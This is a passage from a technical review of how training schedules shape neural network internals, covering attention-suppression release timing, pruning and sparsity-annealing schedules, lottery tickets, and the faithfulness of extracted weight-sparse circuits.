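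Brief suppression made the grammatical heads appear sooner and increased the jump in their score. Longer suppression delayed the jump and made it smaller. When suppression lasted long enough, the jump disappeared, and the heads had not recovered by the end of the runs.

The worst time to release the constraint was around step 6,000, when the loss of the permanently suppressed models began to fall quickly, apparently because they had learned a competing strategy that makes more use of distant words. Models released during this change had worse loss and grammar than those released earlier or later. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured every model exactly 50,000 steps after its release, so differences in recovery time do not explain it.

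Chen and colleagues think the two strategies compete. If grammatical attention develops first, the network learns less of the rival strategy, much as one pathway can crowd out the other in the linear model. They suggest that a short delay lets the network learn other associations, which then help the grammatical heads form.

The reduction in loss is weak evidence for using such a schedule. It was only 0.02 and had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues had also picked step 3,000 because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, and picking the best result in this way favours lucky ones.

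The internal difference may have faded too. Late in training, the CKA similarity between briefly suppressed and ordinary models approached the similarity between ordinary models with different seeds. The output probabilities of a briefly suppressed model and an ordinary one still differed slightly more than those of two ordinary models. CKA ignores rotations, but this comparison includes a seed baseline. The comparison suggests that brief suppression mainly changes when the heads develop, whereas long suppression can change which structures develop.

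The learning rate may have helped erase the early difference. It rose during the first 10,000 steps, and the attention penalty was released at step 3,000, before the rate had peaked. The double-well model predicts that an early constraint has less lasting effect if training is noisy after its release. Nobody has tested this by releasing the penalty at the same step under different learning rates.

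### Timing experiments since 2025

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied Chen's penalty throughout training to two-layer versions of GPT-2. As they train, language models first get better at predicting how long people take to read each word, then get worse. The decline begins around the time specialised attention heads form. The penalty tended to reduce the decline, but switching off individual heads in models trained without it had no consistent effect. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that forming the heads changes what the network learns afterwards. If they are right, removing a component from a finished network does not show all the effects of its formation. The inference is tentative, because the results varied between sets of reading data.

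Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on timing, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The intervention added examples of refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. In some runs it also tagged harmful passages. The intervention began at the start of training or after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the models saw only safe text until then.

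Sam and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using each model's activations. The earlier the intervention began, the better the classifiers worked, especially when the data included tags. But an earlier start also meant more intervention data. Sam and colleagues respond that more of this data did not always make the models safer: with ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% generally behaved most safely.

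That response does not cover the internal result. The classifiers did improve steadily with earlier starts, as one would expect if only the quantity of data mattered. A fairer test would give the models that start later a higher proportion of intervention data, so that the totals match, and then train all the models on the same mixture at the end.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. Traces of the first language persisted, mainly in the lowest layers, and the models relearned it 14% faster than models with no experience of it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model that had never learned the first language. This result is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the retained structure affects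 later learning.

Not all speech models show a clear critical period, though. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) varied when training on a second language began, and models that started it later tended to distinguish its sounds better. The two studies used different training methods as well as different schedules, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a designer should test for a critical period before relying on one.

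*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers a gentler timing change, in which some data from a later training stage is mixed into pretraining. It reports that early exposure affects how a model implements the abilities it acquires later and how well it retains them through further training. Its theory uses a two-layer linear model, so the proposed mechanism still needs to be tested in a large network.

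### Finding release times with a pilot run

These results suggest a way to choose when a constraint should start and stop. The same procedure could help decide when to start and stop pruning, or when to switch from easy to hard data. The designer first does a pilot run to find out when the network's internal structures form.

The pilot should track the structures of interest as well as the loss. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) describes a small language model that learned to follow a girl's name with "she". It got 94% of new test cases right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500, without any visible change in the loss curve. The paper also tracks the average of log p(she) − log p(he), which measures how strongly the model prefers the right pronoun. In the two runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse. A pilot that ended at step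 1,000 would have wrongly suggested that the rule was permanent.

To locate a sudden change in a measure f, Chen and colleagues look for the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose an attention score is 0.21 at step 15,000, 0.23 at 20,000, 0.55 at 25,000 and 0.62 at 30,000. With Δ = 5,000, the expression is 0.30 at step 20,000 and −0.25 at step 25,000, so the change begins at about step 20,000. For a quantity that falls, such as the loss, the designer should reverse the sign first.

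Aoyama and Wilcox use a simpler rule, the first checkpoint where the measure exceeds a threshold, because small fluctuations affect it less. Both rules need frequent checkpoints early in training. Their checkpoints doubled in spacing from 500,000 tokens up to 256 million and were evenly spaced after that.

Choosing a release time calls for two pilots, one without the constraint and one that keeps it on throughout. In Chen's experiment, the ordinary models formed grammatical heads well after step 10,000, but the dangerous change appeared at step 6,000 in the suppressed models. A designer who had looked only at ordinary training might have chosen step 6,000 as a safe release time.

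The pilots must also closely resemble the real run. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares two kinds of attention structure in models with about a billion active parameters. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, reached their final number after 20–23 billion tokens in two models trained on the same data, but after about 6 billion in a model trained on different data. In the first two models, attention sinks, which direct attention to the first token, were only half formed at 264 billion and 419 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox found that batch size shifts the timing too.

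Several transitions can also occur far apart in training. In the Pythia family of language models, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads form at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and heads that represent the task shown in a prompt form at about step 16,000. A constraint aimed at the task heads could probably start long after the induction heads had formed.

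The order of training events may carry over between runs better than their timing. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained on differently ordered data went through the same broad phases but spent different amounts of time in each. A designer can therefore decide when to release the constraint based on a measurement, such as whether an attention score is still below its threshold, instead of releasing it at a fixed step.

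Once the transitions are located, the constraint should be active before the target feature forms, and it should not start or stop during a period of rapid change. The advice to avoid transitions rests mainly on Chen's experiments, which used three seeds per setting, so it is better to test several release times than to rely on it. For the attention penalty, a designer might try releasing at steps 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, and include runs with no penalty and with a permanent one. The release at step 6,000 tests whether ending the penalty during a transition is harmful in the new set-up.

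The designer should test each release time with several seeds and compare the networks both at the same total number of steps and at the same number of steps after release. The best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is, so the designer should check the chosen release time with fresh seeds. Those networks should train for as long as the intended model, because an advantage at 100,000 steps may be gone by 300,000.

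## Choosing a pruning schedule

An engineer who sets a weight budget has to decide how many weights to keep, when to start pruning, and how fast to prune. An attention penalty raises the same questions of timing, but the effects of pruning are harder to undo because training normally stops updating a weight once it has been pruned.

### Dense training, pruning and recovery

Pruning during training has three phases. In the dense phase, the network trains with all its weights. In the pruning phase, the engineer repeatedly sets the smallest weights to zero and trains the rest. In the recovery phase, the mask (the pattern of surviving weights) stays fixed while further training repairs the damage.

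The dense phase needs to be long enough for the weights to settle, because before then their sizes are a poor guide to which ones matter, but short enough to leave time for the network to recover from pruning. In the pruning phase, the designer chooses how sparsity rises, how often to prune and how to rank the weights.

The best-known curve for the pruning phase comes from Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*. If s(t) is the fraction of weights at zero at step t, then

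s(t) = s_f + (s_i − s_f) · (1 − (t − t₀)/(nΔt))³.

Here s_i is the initial sparsity, usually zero, and s_f is the target. Pruning starts at step t₀ and lasts for n intervals of Δt steps. With zero initial sparsity and a target of 80%, sparsity halfway through the phase is 0.8 − 0.8 × (½)³ = 0.70, so the first half removes 70% of the weights and the second half only 10%. Zhu and Gupta chose this shape to prune quickly while the network has many redundant connections and more slowly once few remain.

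Zhu and Gupta (2017) found that whether they pruned every 100 steps or every 1,000 made almost no difference to the final model. The learning rate needed more care, because the network cannot recover from each round of pruning if the rate is very small, and the weights have not yet converged when they are pruned if it is too high. In an image classifier pruned to 87.5% sparsity, accuracy nearly collapsed partway through and then recovered almost as fast, ending at 74.6% compared with 78.1% for the dense network. A sharp drop during pruning is therefore not a sign that the schedule has failed.

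The shape of the curve can greatly affect accuracy at extreme sparsity. *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a small image classifier with 99% of its weights removed reached 62.7% accuracy with the cubic curve, 47.6% with a straight line and 39.9% with a step. Repeating the cubic cycle four more times, with deleted weights allowed to return, raised accuracy to 67.6%. Extra training with the first mask held fixed reached only 64.1%, so some of the original deletions were probably mistakes that an ordinary schedule could not have reversed. *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher accuracy with the cubic curve than with a straight line, at a milder 60% sparsity.

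### What determines the final loss

*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest search over the timing of the three phases. The researchers trained a language model with 162 million parameters 80 times, covering every combination of ten divisions of compute between the phases, four sparsity levels from 20% to 80%, and two training lengths. Starting pruning at 25% of total compute and ending it at 75% gave either the lowest loss or a loss within 0.01 of it. At high sparsity, results were worse if the dense phase took half the compute or if the pruning phase took much more than half. The best learning rate and batch size were close to those for ordinary dense training.

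Jin and colleagues then trained models of 58 million to 468 million parameters with these tuned settings, and found that one formula described the final loss of both sparse and dense models:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E.

N̄ is the average number of active weights over all training steps, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula is a standard one for dense language models, except that N̄ replaces the fixed number of weights. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average, and by 0.03 at 60% sparsity, where they were least accurate.

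The formula is based on the compute spent on each step, which is proportional to the number of active weights. After the earliest part of training, each unit of compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount, so the total improvement depends on the sum of active weights over all the steps, whatever their order. In a larger test, Jin and colleagues pruned a 1.14-billion-parameter model to 50% sparsity and compared it with a dense model that matched its average size over training. The two reached almost the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, although the dense model ended with 1.34 times as many weights.

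A simplified schedule shows how to calculate the average. Suppose a network keeps all its weights for the first quarter of its steps, falls in a straight line to 20% over the next half, and stays there for the last quarter. Its average size, as a fraction of the dense network, is

0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.60.

A network that keeps all its weights for the first half of its training steps and then drops to 20% in a single cut also averages 0.60. If both networks train on the same number of tokens, the formula predicts the same loss for them.

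The average in the actual experiments was lower, about 0.40 for 80% sparsity, because Jin and colleagues divided training by compute rather than by steps. They counted a step as using less compute when fewer weights were active, so a quarter of the compute covered five times as many steps in the recovery phase as in the dense phase. Because they removed a fixed fraction of the remaining weights at each cut, their schedule works out to roughly 10% of steps for dense training, 40% for pruning and 50% for recovery. A designer who reads "25% to 75%" as a fraction of steps would start pruning much later than they did.

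The formula is a guide only to well-chosen schedules, because the researchers fitted it to tuned runs. A single cut can do worse at high sparsity. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned an existing language model, LLaMA-2-7B, to 90% sparsity on two schedules, with the same training set-up and method of ranking weights. The final loss was 2.38 with a cubic schedule and 2.49 with one cut at the start. The cubic run also had more active weights on average during training, so the gap may not be due to pace alone.

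Within the range where the formula works, many routes lead to the same loss. As in the double well, a designer therefore cannot tell from the loss which features a schedule kept.

### An example in which pace decides which feature survives

Suppose a model has to predict y = A + 0.8B, where A and B are independent with mean zero and variance one. Its prediction is a weighted sum of three inputs: A, an exact copy of A, and B. The prediction is perfect whenever the two weights on A add up to 1 and the weight on B is 0.8. Gradient descent from zero finds the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which splits the weight on A equally, giving weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

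Now suppose the final budget is one weight. The table shows magnitude pruning with one cut and with two cuts separated by retraining. Each entry lists the weights on A, the copy of A, and B.

| Stage | One cut | Two cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense training | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
| First cut | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0, 0.8 |
| Retraining | 0, 0, 0.8 | 1.0, 0, 0.8 |
| Second cut | none | 1.0, 0, 0 |
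| Remaining squared error | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The single cut keeps B, even though A matters more, because A's importance is split between two weights. With two cuts, the surviving weight on A grows to 1.0 during retraining, so the second cut removes B, which now has the smaller weight. Both models end with one nonzero weight and cannot improve further under their masks, but they have kept different features.

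The gradual schedule also has the lower error here, so you could detect a difference from the loss, but this depends on the numbers chosen. If y were A + 0.99B, the schedules would still keep different features, but their errors would be almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98.

Without retraining between them, two cuts would remove both weights on A, just as one cut does. If the loss is half the squared error, the surviving weight on A follows 1 − 0.5e^(−t) during retraining, where t is again steps times learning rate. It passes 0.8 at t = 0.92, so the second cut must come at least about 92 steps after the first at a learning rate of 0.01, or 916 steps at 0.001. If the learning rate has already decayed, a gradual schedule can have the same effect as a single cut.

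Random variation may decide which copy of A survives the first cut. This would change the mask, but not the feature, from seed to seed, so differences between masks should not count as differences between features.

The number of weights kept also matters. With two weights instead of one, both schedules would keep B and one copy of A, and both would predict y perfectly after retraining. This suggests that pace matters most when too few weights remain to represent all the features. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025), a broad comparison, is partly consistent with this. Repeated pruning worked better for transformers, and for image networks once more than about 80% of the weights were gone. At lower sparsity, a single cut followed by long enough retraining worked better for the image networks, which the example does not explain. The study measured accuracy and perplexity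 rather than features.

Ranking weights by their estimated effect on the loss would not fix the single cut. A common estimate, which Jang and colleagues used in an approximate form, is ½Hw², where w is the weight and H is the curvature of the loss along it. All three inputs have the same variance, so their weights have the same H and the ranking does not change. The estimate considers each weight separately, so it does not account for how one copy of A can take over from the other.

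### What a pruning mask carries forward

Real networks have too many overlapping features to follow in this way, but researchers have studied what repeated pruning preserves. Much of this work began with Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). Their method trains a network, removes the smallest weights, resets the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeats. If the resulting small network trains as well as the dense one, it is called a winning ticket.

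The starting weights mattered as well as the mask. On handwritten digits, winning tickets matched the original network's accuracy until about 2.9% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall below the original with 21% of the weights remaining. In larger networks, later researchers had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began.

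Unlike the schedules of Zhu and Gupta, iterative pruning with rewinding resets the surviving weights after each round. They lose everything they learned in that round, so only the mask carries over to the next. The number of rounds can therefore affect the final features only by changing which weights survive.

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen et al., 2022) investigated what information the mask contains. A mask restricts training to the subspace of networks in which the deleted weights are zero. The paper found that a round of pruning succeeded when this subspace still intersected the low-error region around the previous network. Training from the rewound weights then led back to that region. At high sparsity, successive networks with full accuracy were linearly connected, and the connection broke at the sparsity where accuracy began to fall.

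However, small changes can add up. In the ImageNet experiments, each successful network was connected to the next, but there was an error barrier between one of the earliest and the last. A designer who checks only that each pruned network stays close to the previous one could still end up far from the dense network.

Their geometry also gives a limit on how much one cut can remove. Rearranging their condition gives

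f < (1/D) · Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²),

where f is the fraction removed and D is the number of weights before the cut. R is the distance that the cut moves the weights. For each direction i, rᵢ is the distance the weights can move before the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. If every rᵢ equals R, the limit is 50%. If every rᵢ is half of R, the limit is 20%. The low-error region gets narrower as pruning proceeds, so later cuts need to be smaller.

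The condition treats the mask as a random subspace, and it predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights before failing because small weights tend to lie in directions where the loss is flatter. Paul and colleagues used this geometry to adjust the size of each cut, and on one image task reached the same sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

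They also found that retraining has to produce new small weights. Rewinding the weights did this, as did restarting the learning-rate schedule from its high values. Retraining at the final low learning rate did not, and pruning then failed at lower sparsity. The same process occurred in the example with A and B, where retraining changed which weight was smallest. A designer can check for new small weights by plotting the sizes of the surviving weights before each cut. If few have appeared, the network needs more training or a higher learning rate before the next cut.

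These measurements suggest that much of a pruning schedule's lasting effect comes through the mask, though none of them identifies a feature. Paul and colleagues describe a supporting experiment by Utku Evci and colleagues, who took a mask from gradual pruning, applied it to weights from early in training and trained again. The resulting network was linearly connected to the original pruned network and computed a similar function.

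### Local features from repeated pruning

The best evidence that repeated pruning changes features comes from simple image classifiers. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer starts with a connection to every pixel, so the design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained such a network in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, using 1.3 million photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. In each round, they removed 30% of the remaining weights and rewound the rest.

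When about 1% of the weights remained, the best-connected neurons had kept inputs from small patches or short lines of pixels. With their final weights, many resembled the edge and colour detectors of convolutional networks, whose designers build in local connections. Accuracy on a 1,000-class task rose from under 9% to over 12%. When Pellegrini and Biroli used only a small part of the data, the accuracy gain disappeared and the surviving connections looked much like those left by random pruning. The local features therefore depended on the data as well as the pruning method.

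In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared this procedure with a single cut and with random pruning. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it. To measure its width, they counted how often two surviving inputs to the same neuron lay a given distance and direction apart, fitted a bell curve to the counts, and took the curve's standard deviation as the width.

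Ten rounds of pruning that each remove 30% of the remaining weights leave 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the original weights. Redman and colleagues trained three networks for each method and found that, at this sparsity, repeated pruning gave narrower and cleaner receptive fields than a single cut. The single cut still gave much narrower fields than random pruning, so magnitude pruning produced some of the effect without repetition.

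They also measured how selectively each neuron responded, using the kurtosis of its total input λ:

kurtosis = E[(λ − λ̄)⁴] / (E[(λ − λ̄)²])².

Here E is the average over images and λ̄ is the mean of λ. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a neuron whose λ is near the mean on most images but far from it on a few, as an edge detector's might be. Kurtosis rose almost steadily with repeated pruning and ended higher than after a single pruning step, while random pruning did not raise it significantly. No local features appeared when the researchers trained on artificial images with the same averages and pairwise correlations as the photographs but no sharp edges.

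To see why repetition helped, they calculated how removing each weight would change the kurtosis. On average, removing weights that were about to be pruned had a different effect from removing those that would survive longer. For example, removing the weights pruned in round 8 would have made the neurons less selective at any point in the first six rounds, but more selective after round 7. As with B in the earlier example, whether a weight was worth keeping depended on which others had already been removed.

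The comparison between repeated and single pruning does not isolate the effect of pace, because repeated pruning includes a full training run in every round and therefore much more training overall. A fairer test would train the dense network for the same total time before pruning it once, although the extra training in the repeated method can affect the result only through the mask. The comparison also matches the networks on sparsity rather than loss. Local receptive fields make first-layer neurons easier to describe, but these neurons can still be polysemantic.

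More recent work on features has focused on which weights to remove. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) returned to the Picbreeder pictures, including the skull, and trained ordinary networks to draw them. They then repeatedly removed one neuron from pairs with very similar activity and retrained the rest. For the skull, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons drew clearer, more symmetrical parts of the image.

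To score a network, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that passed this test. At the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods, including the lottery ticket procedure, scored zero on all three pictures, while removing similar neurons always scored above zero. The automated judge makes this a rough measure, but the result is a warning that repeated pruning does not by itself produce reusable features. Removing one of two similar neurons reduces the redundancy that hid the importance of A.

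Studies of fully trained language models have also compared ranking methods and sparsity levels, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rare features survived better than common ones. These studies do not show whether a slower schedule would have kept different features.

For high sparsity, a gradual schedule is the sensible default because it usually gives a better model, and the receptive-field results also tend to favor it. A designer could test whether pace affects the features in a particular network by comparing the two schedules that average 0.60, the straight-line ramp and the single cut at the midpoint. They have the same final sparsity, number of steps and total compute, and Jin's formula predicts equal loss. A third schedule that also averages 0.60 would cut from 100% to 60% after a quarter of the steps and from 60% to 20% after three quarters. The single cut leaves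 more time for recovery than the other two schedules, so the designer should extend all the runs until the loss has settled before comparing their features.

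## Annealing weight sparsity during pretraining to obtain small circuits

Researchers usually prune networks to reduce their size or compute without losing accuracy. Some have instead made the weights sparse during training to trace how the finished network works. A schedule for this purpose has to produce small, faithful circuits as well as a low loss.

### A penalty on long connections

An early method of this kind is brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, tested on small networks. They gave each neuron a position in space and made long connections cost more than short ones. The training objective is

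loss = prediction error + λ · Σ d|w|,

where w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, and the sum runs over all connections. (Biases carry a similar charge.) If every connection had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Charging for length also encourages neurons that work together to sit close together, so that separate parts of the computation become visible in a drawing of the network.

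Gradient descent often left long connections in place, because moving a neuron's role to a better position would mean building new connections while the old ones still worked. Liu and colleagues therefore tried swapping important neurons with others in the same layer every 200 steps, and kept any swap that shortened the connections. The weights moved with the neurons, so the network's outputs did not change.

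The resulting networks were often easy to read. When two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate parts. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. Performance dropped more on some tasks. For example, the error on a formula for the distance between two points rose more than tenfold, although it was still small.

For the formulas, the penalty strength λ was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000, and 0.001 for the last 5,000. For modular addition, all three values were 100 times higher. For a small transformer and for the digits, λ rose in four stages from 0.001 to 0.3.

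Liu and colleagues do not explain why they raised the penalty and then lowered it, but a small example suggests what this could do. Suppose a feature passes through two weights in a row, u and v, and should have strength s. The objective is

½(uv − s)² + λ(|u| + |v|).

If both weights equal some positive number w, gradient descent stops where w(s − w²) = λ. The left-hand side is at most 2(s/3)^(3/2), which is 0.38 for a weak feature with s = 1 and 3.08 for a strong one with s = 4. A penalty above that maximum drives both weights to zero. They then stay there under any positive penalty, because the prediction error can increase one weight only if the other is nonzero.

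Suppose both features start with w = 0.5. A constant penalty of 0.1 keeps both. If the penalty goes from 0.1 to 1 and back to 0.1, as in the modular addition schedule, the weak feature disappears in the middle phase and does not return. The strong feature survives at a strength of 3.46 and recovers to 3.95 once the penalty falls. Both runs end with the same objective but different features. In this example, the peak penalty determines which features survive, and the final penalty determines how much the survivors shrink. The single weight in the earlier convex example instead grew back as soon as the penalty was low enough.

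The published runs do not show whether this happened in the real networks, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the three-phase schedule with a penalty held constant at the schedule's final value. They did test sensitivity to chance, and found that adding noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights noticeably changed part of the finished modular addition network. They suspect that training has many branching points where a tiny disturbance sends the weights to a different basin. The networks still shared a tree-like layout, so chance affected the details more than the overall organisation.

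### Keeping only the largest weights at every step

Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights directly instead of penalising them. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent, updates every weight, including those currently at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

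Unlike in ordinary pruning, a deleted weight can return here, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise survive. If that smallest weight is 0.05 and a deleted weight receives an update of 0.03, the second part of the step resets the deleted weight to zero, so the next update starts from zero again.

The procedure normally leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron with no connections would be unlikely to recover. This rule raised the loss and may have preserved some unnecessary neurons, and Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use it again.

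The allowed fraction of nonzero weights falls in a straight line from 100% to the target over the first half of training, then stays constant. If f is the target and p is the fraction of training completed, the allowed fraction during the first half is

1 − (1 − f) · p/0.5.

For the largest and sparsest models, it worked better to spread the decline over the first 80% of training.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser networks need higher learning rates, so during annealing they multiplied an ordinary warmup-and-decay schedule by 1/√L0. Without this factor, annealing brought no benefit. One possible reason is that the surviving weights are larger in a sparser network, so a deleted weight needs a larger update to displace one of them.

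The table compares the straight-line schedule with two alternatives for reaching the sparsest models' target of one weight in 1,000: Zhu and Gupta's cubic curve, and an exponential curve that removes the same fraction of the remaining weights at every step. The learning-rate factor is relative to its starting value.

| Share of annealing completed | Nonzero weights, straight line | Learning-rate factor, straight line | Nonzero weights, cubic | Nonzero weights, exponential |
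|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 3.1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 9.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 31.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At this target, a linear schedule ends with something close to a single cut. The last 1% of the annealing period removes about 91% of the weights still left at that point, while the learning-rate factor more than triples. The same schedule would end much more gradually with a milder target, such as keeping 10% of weights.

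### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues trained their main models, which had eight layers, on Python code written by other language models. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

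The search attaches an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to the network's shared channels. It trains the switches to lower the task loss while keeping as few nodes as possible. A node that is switched off is held at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. Because the results depend heavily on the search settings, the researchers tried 256 settings for each model and task.

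Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal loss on the training data. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

Sparser weights give smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both circuit size and loss. A wider network has more places to put each connection, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

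The string-closing circuit is the clearest product of this method. Gao and colleagues described its attention head as using a constant query, the signal that determines what the head looks for. To check this, they fixed the query at one value across all the training data, not just the string-closing examples. The loss rose by 0.000026, less than a fifth of the increase from setting the query to zero. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning throughout the training data.

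Other circuits needed more work by hand. The six-channel account of bracket counting leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two signals to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, although their checks suggested it was harmless here. They still used the simplified account to predict correctly that an unmatched bracket in a code comment before a flat list can make the model close two brackets instead of one.

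A different measure of interpretability gave the opposite trend. Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values, because a feature that is only on or off is easier to describe than one whose strength also carries information. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, networks with more nonzero weights were generally less impaired by this change. Allowing fewer nonzero weights may therefore produce circuits with fewer parts but make each part's signal harder to describe.

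### What the schedule ablations show

Gao and colleagues ran several ablations on the schedule, each changing one part of the training method to see what it contributed. They judged the results mainly by loss and circuit size.

The most informative one began as a programming mistake. The main weights followed the linear schedule, but the biases and the tables that convert between words and activations went from dense to sparse within a few steps midway through training. Fixing the mistake made both loss and circuit size very slightly worse, so the researchers kept the original behavior.

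The final weight budget was the same with and without the mistake, so this is direct evidence that a schedule can affect circuit size. The evidence is weak because the effect was tiny and the paper does not compare it with seed variation. A follow-up experiment could deliberately keep the input and output tables dense while the internal connections become sparse, and test several delays before making the tables sparse too.

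Gao and colleagues say that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially, but they also report that schedules which became sparse within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. A brief dense phase may be enough if everything else is well tuned, but they do not say how the fast schedules affected circuit size.

The similar loss is surprising given Jin and colleagues' formula, which predicts loss from the average number of active weights during training. With a target of one active weight in 1,000, a linear decline over the first half of training keeps an average of 25% of the weights active over the whole run. A network that becomes sparse almost immediately keeps an average of little more than 0.1%, about 250 times fewer, so the formula would predict a much higher loss for it. However, Jin and colleagues fitted the formula to networks that were at most 80% sparse,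 and it probably does not extend to 99.9%.

In a replication, Jacob Drori replaced the linear schedule with an exponential one because it slightly lowered the loss. For a target of one weight in 500, the exponential schedule keeps an average of 8% of the weights over the run, compared with 25% for the linear schedule. A designer who cares only about loss therefore has little reason to keep a network dense for long when the target is highly sparse. But no comparison of circuits was reported for either the fast schedules or the exponential one.

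Training for longer reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a schedule could make circuits smaller merely by slowing learning. It is unclear why the circuits grew, because the annealing period is a fixed fraction of training and a longer run therefore both anneals more slowly and spends more steps at the final sparsity. An experimenter could separate these two changes by keeping the number of annealing steps fixed and extending only the final phase.

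The ablations show that changing the schedule can affect how well a network learns, and perhaps how large its circuits are, but none of them compares the features. Two schedules could both produce circuits of 50 connections, and those circuits could contain the same features or entirely different ones.

A suitable experiment would be to train several networks with each schedule (linear, exponential and nearly immediate) and match neurons between networks by their activity on the same text. Weight sparsity makes this comparison easier because individual neurons are often reasonable candidates for features.

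The fast schedule would spend much more time at its final sparsity, and circuits grew with longer training, so comparing the networks only at the end of training could bias the comparison against it. Also comparing them at equal times after annealing ends would show whether the extra time explains any difference in circuit size.

### Whether the extracted circuits are faithful

All these results about circuit size depend on the search that finds the circuits. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) argues that the search can find a circuit that the full network does not use.

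Drori trained two-layer networks on simple English stories, keeping between one in 64 and one in 500 weights nonzero, and compared them with a dense network. The main result mostly held up. On two tasks about pronouns, all three sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On a task about question marks, two of the three did, but by a smaller margin.

The circuits also looked understandable, but they failed several tests of faithfulness. In one test, Drori replaced a sensible task with a meaningless one in which the circuit had to complete a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No network trained on ordinary stories should have a mechanism for this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.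 The difference in size is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still small enough that a researcher might mistake the circuit for a real mechanism.

In other cases, the circuit performed the task correctly but used a different method from the full network. In the full network, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose a pronoun. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, which still gave the right answer because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names. Some nodes also responded to different inputs in the circuit. One was active on male names in the full network and on female names in the circuit.

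The most worrying test concerned new inputs. The network had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could then succeed by following either of two rules:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
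- Use the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

When both people have the same gender, only the first rule gives the right answer. The full network was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs produced a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of those circuits followed the second rule and assigned almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

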